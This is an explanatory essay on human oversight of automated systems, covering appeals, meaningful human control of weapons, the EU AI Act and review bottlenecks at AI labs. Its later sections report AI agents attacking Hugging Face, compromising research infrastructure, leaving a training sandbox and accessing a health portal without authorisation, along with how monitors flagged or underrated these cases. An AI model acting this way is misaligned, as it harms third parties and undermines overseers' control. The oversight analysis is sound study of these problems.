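Finally, the shop should record why each appeal succeeded, because different mistakes need different remedies. If couriers often deliver to the wrong house, the agent should ask customers about it before refusing. If the agent keeps misreading receipts, the manager should recalibrate it. If a clause is unfair, the policy writer should change it and reopen the refusals that depended on it. Reopening them also helps customers who were too busy or discouraged to appeal.

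The manager has to be more careful about changing the threshold. Successful appeals are always evidence for refusing fewer claims, because they come only from customers who were refused. If she loosens the threshold after each one, complaints will fall and the change will look like a success, but the shop will pay more and more invalid claims that nobody reports. She should compare the appeals with a random audit of the claims the agent paid.

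### A right to contest, or a right to a person?

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should give people a right to challenge significant decisions made by AI. They argue partly from due process, the principle that people should have a chance to be heard when someone exercises power over them. They also point to procedures Americans already use, such as disputing a credit card charge or the removal of a video over copyright. Companies handle huge numbers of these disputes without a judge, so a right to contest AI decisions needn't mean a trial for each one.

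Aziz Huq, another law professor, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) against a general right to have a human decide instead of a machine. He considers four possible justifications and finds none sufficient: that humans are more accurate, that people need a human in order to take part and receive reasons, that machines treat people too little as individuals, and that automation harms society more widely. In most cases he would prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

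Huq is right that a human decision isn't valuable merely because a human made it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, so a right to have one of them review your case wouldn't be worth much. Improving the machine also helps everyone, while appeals mainly help people with the time and confidence to complain. Those people may well be richer and better educated than the rest, so a generous appeals system could make outcomes less equal.

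But calibration wouldn't have helped the woman with the missing lamp. The agent was 99% sure and right 99% of the time, so she would have had no complaint under a right to a well-calibrated decision, and she would still have lost $200. She needs a chance to say what happened, which Kaminski and Urban's right gives her. That right doesn't conflict with wanting a better agent.

A person may not need to hear every appeal. If the customer sends a letter from number 41 confirming the mistake, the agent could read it, reverse its decision and pay her within a minute, which most customers would prefer to waiting a week for a human. The case for a person is stronger when the customer thinks the agent has misunderstood her evidence, since the same agent is likely to misunderstand it again. It is also stronger when she objects to the policy itself. The agent can apply a rule about signatures to her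 claim, but somebody at the shop has to decide whether customers should bear the cost of the courier's mistakes.

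## What makes human control meaningful?

Human control is meaningful when human reasons govern a system's behaviour and people can fairly be held responsible for it. A person can review a system's decisions before they take effect, with full authority to change them, and still have no real influence, as a Dutch appeal court suspected of Uber's reviewers. Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a debate about weapons, and philosophers have since tried to work out what it requires of other systems.

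### Control over individual attacks

In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry thought letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Meanwhile, the government was promising Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

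The British campaign group Article 36 objected that this promise needed a definition. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, and argued that this alone isn't enough control. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", which has at least three requirements. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the area, the reason for suggesting each target, and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 (2015) added that control has to be more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

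The group's main argument was about the laws of war, which forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can give a formula for what counts as excessive, so the group thought that deciding this requires a moral judgement, which only a person can make.

Anti-missile guns on ships are a difficult case for the view that setting a system's parameters does not give a person meaningful control over it. The guns fire automatically because a sailor would be too slow. Their defenders argue that they are lawful because the operator understands the sensors and controls where and for how long the gun is active. But place and duration are parameters, so anyone who accepts these guns has to accept that setting parameters is sometimes enough, if the parameters are tight and the operator understands them.

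The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, instead requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials told a UN meeting in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement doesn't require manual control. A captain who switches on her ship's anti-missile gun has used her judgement, even though she approves none of the shots. This standard suits such guns better than Article 36's wording, but it sets no minimum. The directive requires thorough testing, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons, but the department decides how much judgement is "appropriate".

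### Where the UN talks stand

Part of the difficulty is that people often shorten Article 36's phrase to "meaningful human control", which leaves out what is being controlled. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that the shortened phrase could refer to control over weapons, their critical functions, or individual attacks.

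The UN talks on autonomous weapons have avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In December 2025 the chair's draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the wording was "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, a Greek delegate accepted this wording because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had argued that the description of the control matters more than the term.

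The description also became weaker. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to keep a requirement that weapons identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this essential to meaningful human control. That seems right, because a commander who can't predict what a weapon will hit doesn't control the attack just by launching it. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text doesn't mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

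A smaller change, to a paragraph on understanding these weapons, may matter as much. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the talks, the chair explains that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new draft would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". A commander could meet that standard by having a manual that explains the weapon, even if she had never read it.

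States already interpret the agreed text differently. Turkey's delegate said the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its own methods. The United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

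In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026)). In November the convention's members gave themselves until 2028 to reach an agreement but didn't commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). A group of government experts will recommend whether the result should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

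### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the best-known philosophical definition. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. A driver who would brake for a child has this kind of control over her driving, but loses it if she has a seizure.

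Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to whole systems of people, machines and organisations. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many people and devices stand between those reasons and the outcome.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects. It is enough if she is in a position to understand these things.

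Tracing explains how people can be responsible for events they no longer control. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we can trace his crash back to his decision to drink.

Suppose a reviewer at the shop approves 300 of the agent's recommended refunds a day without opening the files. She would approve a claim even if its file contained an excellent reason to refuse, so her approval doesn't make the shop any more responsive to reasons. She may also not know what the agent checked, and may assume that the software company is responsible for mistakes. In that case, her approval contributes nothing to tracking or tracing, even though the shop can't pay the refunds without it.

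A well-set policy can satisfy both conditions even if nobody approves each claim. Suppose the policy writer has carefully considered which broken goods the shop should pay for, and the manager has used audited claims to set the threshold. Both know that a good fake photograph can fool the agent, and both accept that they must answer for its mistakes. If a customer writes that she dropped the lamp herself, the agent refuses her claim for the reason the policy writer had in mind. Nobody has considered her case individually, but the decision follows people's reasons and somebody can defend it.

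The shop can test for tracking by changing one fact in an old claim. Moving the purchase date back three years should change the agent's decision, but changing the customer's name should not. The test can't cover facts missing from the file, such as the lamp's delivery to number 41, so appeals also help with tracking.

To check the tracing condition, the owner can ask who knows what the agent does when the courier's website is down, and who will take responsibility for a wrong refusal. If the manager names the policy writer and the policy writer names the software company, the condition probably isn't met.

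### Is the theory too loose?

Tracking and tracing are abstract, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control*, proposed four properties that designers can work towards:

1. The system has an explicit range of morally significant situations in which it may operate. For example, the refund agent may handle broken lamps but not injuries.
2. People and the system have compatible representations of the task and of each other. If the policy writer counts a hidden fault as damage, the agent should too, and she should know what it can't detect.
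3. A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system. A reviewer who can't open the courier's record shouldn't take the blame for missing something in it.
4. Explicit links connect what the system does to people who know that they are responsible. A log could show which clause led to a refusal and who approved that clause.

These are easier to check than the original conditions, but they don't settle whose reasons the system should track. The customer wants her money back, while the manager wants to cut refunds by a fifth. An agent that finds excuses to refuse valid claims is responding to a human reason, though a bad one. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out that the tracking condition could refer either to people's actual motives or to the reasons that really count in favour of an action. If it means actual motives,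 a fraudulent shop can meet the condition. If it means good reasons, the shop has to decide what it owes its customers before it can tell whether it controls its agent. The second reading is more plausible, but it makes the condition much less useful as a neutral test.

The theory may also be too permissive. Tracing requires only one suitable person, who could be a designer who left the company two years ago. Article 36 would object that tracing doesn't require anyone to consider the individual attack. The same gap matters less for a $200 refund, because an appeal can reverse it. Somebody who accepts the theory could demand more as the stakes rise, and require a lethal weapon to have a person who understands each attack when it happens. But the requirements would then depend largely on the stakes, and the theory provides no way to determine how much more to demand.

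### What the overseer herself needs

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions apply to a whole system, so an organisation can satisfy them and still have an ineffective reviewer. Sterz and colleagues focused on the individual overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise the conditions in *Challenges of Human Oversight*: the overseer must have causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions.

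Any of these four conditions can be missing while the others are present. A reviewer lacks causal power if the agent has already sent the money when she sees the claim. She lacks access to knowledge if the agent's summary leaves out the photograph. Self-control means being able to decide what to do and then do it, which gets hard after six hours of nearly identical claims. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks she is there to reduce. A reviewer who only wants to clear her queue by five o'clock lacks them, and can be a bad overseer even if she has all the power and information she needs.

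Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. They reason that an overseer needs power, knowledge and self-control to be effective, and that these same conditions make it fair to hold her responsible. So an employer who denies its reviewer the courier's record makes her less effective and loses much of its right to blame her.

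Meeting the four conditions may not be enough to make oversight effective. Anthropic's testers could read and stop every command, yet most of them approved the dangerous one. Either they lacked one of the conditions in a way that is hard to see from outside, or a person can meet all four and still miss most errors. The conditions are a good checklist for diagnosing why oversight is failing, but an employer still has to measure whether it works.

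### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person can play a similar part in an automated system. When something goes wrong, the person takes the blame for behaviour they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

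On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the software recognised the emergency, a feature meant to prevent needless braking delayed its response by a second. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

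Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years' probation.

Vasquez isn't a perfect example of a crumple zone, because she had real control. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her less hard. On Sterz's conditions, Vasquez had the power to brake and could have known what was happening by looking up. But people are notoriously bad at watching a system that almost never needs intervention, and Uber gave her that job, then removed her colleague and rarely checked her performance. It would have been reasonable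 to blame Vasquez for using her phone and Uber for relying on her alone, but only Vasquez was prosecuted.

### Is anybody responsible?

A crumple zone puts too much blame on one person. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias worried about the opposite problem, harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. He argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee its behaviour, but a machine that learns while it is in use can come to behave in ways that its makers and operators couldn't foresee. He concluded that nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do, and that society must either give them up or accept this gap in responsibility.

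Some states have made this argument in the weapons talks too. ThePrint reports that they want new rules because the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't foresee the particular harm. The shop's manager can't predict which refunds the agent will get wrong, but she chose a threshold at which she expects some errors, so she can hardly deny any responsibility for them. Daniel Tigard argues more broadly in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but doesn't think they are always bad. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he suggests that handing some terrible choices to a machine could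 spare people a moral burden, for example when a hospital must decide which patient gets the last ventilator.

The first reply narrows the gap but doesn't quite close it. If a careful company tests a system well, warns its customers, and the system still does something no reasonable person would have expected, it is hard to say who deserves blame. Somebody can still owe compensation and an explanation, since people often pay for accidents that weren't their fault. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci similarly separate blame from the duty to explain and the duty to prevent harm. Having nobody to blame is probably the least harmful of these gaps, because the shop can survive that as long as somebody is responsible for preventing the next mistake.

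Danaher's suggestion seems more doubtful. A hospital that gives the choice to a machine has still decided how the machine will choose, so the burden moves to whoever writes the rule.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can make things worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. It also argues that, by assuming people can, the policies let governments feel justified in using faulty or controversial algorithms. If somebody objects that a risk score is unreliable, the agency can answer that an official makes the final decision. The official can then take the blame if that decision is wrong.

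Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show evidence that people can oversee this one in the way it proposes. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence, and the agency should need democratic approval to go ahead.

Removing a weak safeguard doesn't help if the government keeps the algorithm. Even Michigan's benefit-fraud system was wrong less often when a person was involved. Green would say Michigan should never have used the system, and he is probably right in that case. But his test also needs to compare an algorithm fairly with officials deciding alone, who can be biased and inconsistent too.

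A second reply is that nobody can prove in advance that oversight will work. Langer and colleagues hold that organisations can achieve effective oversight only by trying, measuring and improving it. This is a reason to run trials, which can produce much of the evidence Green calls for without putting anyone at risk. For example, the London test of Google's mammogram AI exposed a badly set threshold before it could affect any patient.

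In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux starts from Green's pessimism about overseers to design better oversight. He argues that institutions should plan for overseers who may be incompetent or have bad incentives, for instance by having them decide together and holding them accountable for their decisions. This is compatible with Green's proposal, and an agency would need something like it to pass Green's test.

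Green's demand for evidence is hard to dispute, given how badly reviewers have performed in experiments. The requirement for public approval is more debatable. It makes sense for a system that decides who loses their benefits, but a council that also had to vote on its parking software would soon approve software without reading the evidence.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight, which Article 14 requires for high-risk systems. These include many of the systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Software that ranks job applicants is a better example than a shop's refund agent, which probably isn't high-risk.

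Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that develops the software, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the deployer, the employer that uses it.

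Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) Understand what the software can and can't do, and monitor it for faults. She should know, for example, that it handles foreign qualifications badly.
- (b) Stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This matters most when the software makes recommendations to people.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean that an applicant ranks above 80% of the others, or that she has an 80% chance of doing well.
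- (d) Decide not to use the software, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate.

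Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor the software, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the software presents a serious risk. It must tell the affected workers before using such a system at work.

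None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### What the law leaves out

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
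| Causal power | The ability to override and stop the system, and the authority to do it | A minimum time for each case |
| Access to knowledge | Understanding of the system and its output | Access to evidence outside the system, such as an applicant's explanation |
| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias, plus training and support | Limits on workload or shift length |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing directly | Rules on bonuses, quotas and conflicts of interest |
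| Tracking | Oversight aimed at risks to health, safety and rights | Reasons that don't involve those risks |
| Tracing | An overseer who can understand the system, and companies with legal duties | A person who knows that she will answer for the outcome |

The law is strongest on the overseer's power and knowledge, which are the easiest conditions to build into software or write into a job description. The clause on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because an overseer can know that people trust machines too much and still do it herself. Even doctors with AI training have followed a model's bad advice. A law also can't make an overseer care about the applicants, but it could stop her employer from paying her per file closed.

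Article 14 also covers only part of human oversight, because it concerns oversight while a system is in use. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a law professor who spoke at the seminar that Langer and colleagues organised, notes that oversight can also mean deciding how to design a system or examining its output after somebody contests it. She points out that the article's duties don't apply to systems that only perform "a preparatory task", and asks how to interpret that exception. The exception could matter a great deal, because an omission from a software-generated summary can determine the outcome of a case before the official opens the file.

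Article 14 mostly omits Green's burden of proof. Its first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but the article sets no detection rate and doesn't require a trial with real overseers. An employer could give a reviewer a good manual and a stop button but assign her 300 applications a day, then blame her when she misses a biased ranking. She could argue that this isn't the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, and if regulators and courts agree, that requirement will help overseers more than the stop button does.

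## Can people keep up with the AI systems inside AI companies?

AI companies have a harder time keeping up with their agents than an employer whose reviewer can't keep up with 300 job applications a day. The employer can hire a second reviewer, but the companies' agents keep producing more work, and some of it goes into building the next models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects self-reported figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which each say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

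Writing code faster helps only until another step becomes the slowest. Suppose writing takes 60% of the time needed for a code change and review takes 40%. If AI makes writing ten times as fast, the change takes 46% as long as before, and no further speed-up in writing can bring that below 40%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June 2026. Companies can respond by reviewing code faster, reviewing less of it or writing less of it.

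### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the two levels that matter most. At AL3, "collaborates", Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

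By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so close collaboration (AL3) still made up at least 64%.

When Claude leads, people still ask for the work, correct its course and approve the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding what they approve. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

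According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index from a sample of about 15,000 tasks in July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, which it sorted into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom. Claude researched how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

Anthropic's model therefore rated its own contribution. A more serious weakness is that the records may look much the same whether a supervisor studies every result or approves everything unread. The index can show how much work people hand to Claude, but it is poor evidence of how well they supervise it.

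It is probably still better than asking staff for their impressions. The outside evaluator METR criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in a February risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objects that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

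### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company's usage data fit this description, since very little of what its coding agents wrote was high-level planning.

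The announcement rests on OpenAI's own measurements, but unlike Anthropic's index, it reports how often people had to step in. Over about six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so people probably step in more often on tasks of several days.

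A researcher may intervene because she has changed her mind rather than because the task was going wrong. If nobody intervened, the task may have gone well, or nobody may have been watching. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Agents do so much work that it is hard for people to watch it closely. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, a researcher who spent two hours a day checking agents would have about five minutes for each hour of agent work.

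### How many reviewers would it take?

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. If each agent raised one question a day and a person needed five minutes to answer it, answering them all would take 2,500 hours a day, or about 313 reviewers working eight hours without a break. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $250,000 a day. Keeping waits short would take more people, because questions arrive in clumps.

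In practice, Anthropic sends people far fewer cases. Mint reports that software checks every action before it runs. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads records of finished work and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

If each escalated case takes an hour to review, 50 cases take one person little more than a working week. The number of reviewers a company needs therefore depends on both its escalation threshold and the number of agents it runs.

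The risk is in the other 99,950 flagged records. If one in 1,000 of them is serious, people miss about 100 serious cases a week, twice the number of cases they see. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 of these records, chosen at random, and find nothing serious. At five minutes each, this takes 250 hours, a week of full-time work for about six people. A company with 30,000 agents can staff that, though a subtle problem may take much longer than five minutes to spot.

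### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on what happens to review comes from outside the AI labs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before the company merges it into the product.

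The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the typical pull request got larger, so they weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Review changed much more:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
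| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume of pull requests tripled, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, so they didn't do less careful reviewing in total. The increase was roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but silently approved about twice as many. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

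Code quality didn't visibly suffer. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that the missing reviews didn't matter. A company reverts a change only when somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. AI authorship and AI review also grew together, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers caught as much as people would have.

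The researchers also did not randomise who used AI. Their main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by about 1.5 times, and some of their other methods give a smaller effect. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on what other firms could expect.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations and found that the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their former rate on changes with signs of AI use and 46% on others. People seem to be writing about as many comments as before, but on far more code. Some accounts submit hundreds of changes a quarter, mostly with automation tools. The share of their changes that a human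 reviewed fell from about half to less than 30%, partly because the mix of active projects changed.

The cost of human review is harder to find than the cost of AI. He and colleagues report that the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. The later figure is about $19 per pull request and leaves out reviewers' time. At $100 an hour, a 12-minute review would cost about as much as the AI did. Giving every pull request such a review would take about nine hours a month per developer. Many companies could afford this, but 12 minutes may not be enough to understand a change that the developer named as its author hasn't read.

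### When OpenAI's overseers found out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. OpenAI could therefore stop the work, but it did so by switching off a service that many projects shared.

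OpenAI then wrote a rule for smaller emergencies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that software monitors the models and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. This is a sensible default because it has staff pause the activity when they are unsure.

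On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to prevent this. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor flagged this after about 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert and nobody had ruled it a false alarm, the run should have stopped more than an hour and a half earlier.

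Somebody was examining the case within 20 minutes, so more reviewers would hardly have helped. The delay came after that, before anyone intervened, and OpenAI has revised its procedures for intervening. It also found that its monitor had underrated the seriousness of some similar cases. When an agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, OpenAI had sometimes wrongly taken this as a sign that the agent hadn't reached the outside.

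Another incident went unnoticed for far longer, 54 days. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened some private files. The authorities said it didn't reach anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered the incident on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, so a stop button would have been no use at the time. The company told the Australian government on 10 September.

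### Who rules on a pause?

When a company's leaders decide whether to halt training, they are adjudicating an escalated case with very high stakes. OpenAI made at least three such rulings in 2026:

| Decision | Evidence behind it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| July: shut down a training service, then pause some training for two weeks | Agents had attacked Hugging Face and compromised OpenAI's research systems | The attack itself, because it hit another company |
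| 7 August: restrict work on Astra, a model it hadn't yet released | Early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | OpenAI's own account of the evidence |
| Late September: pause training of its latest models | Agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, and one had left its training environment | The agencies' records of their own websites |

Reports differ on what prompted the September pause. Mediafax links it to the 20 September incident. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) says the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing the government cases. Both events may have contributed.

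In September, OpenAI said it would resume frontier training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That leaves OpenAI to choose the safeguards and judge whether they are good enough, although every week of delay hurts the company. On 23 October it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which has a section on resuming training.

Outsiders can sometimes see part of what happened. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and the department found no sign that its site had been affected. Outside investigators may find traces of such attempts on other people's systems, but they can't see how many similar attempts appear in the company's own records.

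### Can AI reviewers fill the gap?

People can't do the first check on everything AI systems do. Spending five seconds on each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's software examined in August would take about 1.4 million hours, or the full-time work of about 8,700 people for that month. Monitoring by software is cheap by comparison. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

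Bodkin and colleagues argue that without proof that AI review is adequate, companies have no reason to accept it as a substitute for human understanding. They are right to demand evidence, but human reviewers should have to meet the same standard. In Anthropic's permission study, the automated check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did.

Companies should test human and AI reviewers on the same faults. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others to have an AI sabotage research and see whether the oversight system detects it. This measures the detection rate only for the kinds of sabotage that testers thought to try. Two copies of a model may also overlook the same fault. People would do more good by checking random samples of what the AI reviewers cleared than by skimming as many alerts as possible.

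### Sampling what people understand

A company can also test how well its staff understand a sample of their work. In the "comprehension audits" that Bodkin and colleagues propose, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible. Staff may use AI to find and display the work, but not to answer. Together, they must be able to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They needn't explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can.

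If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until somebody understands it. Staff get little notice so they can't cram, and a failure mustn't count against them in performance reviews.

The number of audits follows from a simple formula. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 10%, 22 audits have a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the company's staff.

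That is little effort for learning whether people have broadly lost track of their own research. But random audits are a poor way to find one dangerous change. If only one piece of work in 1,000 is bad, 22 audits have about a 2% chance of including it. Staff can also understand a design perfectly and still be wrong about whether it is safe. Nobody has yet tried the audits at an AI lab, so it is unknown how reliably auditors would grade them.

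### Slowing the work down

A company could instead limit its output to what people can review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, if reviewers kept writing comments at the same pace, getting back to comments on 39% of pull requests would mean cutting the number of pull requests by nearly half. Each developer would produce about 24 a month, barely more than before the company set its goal.

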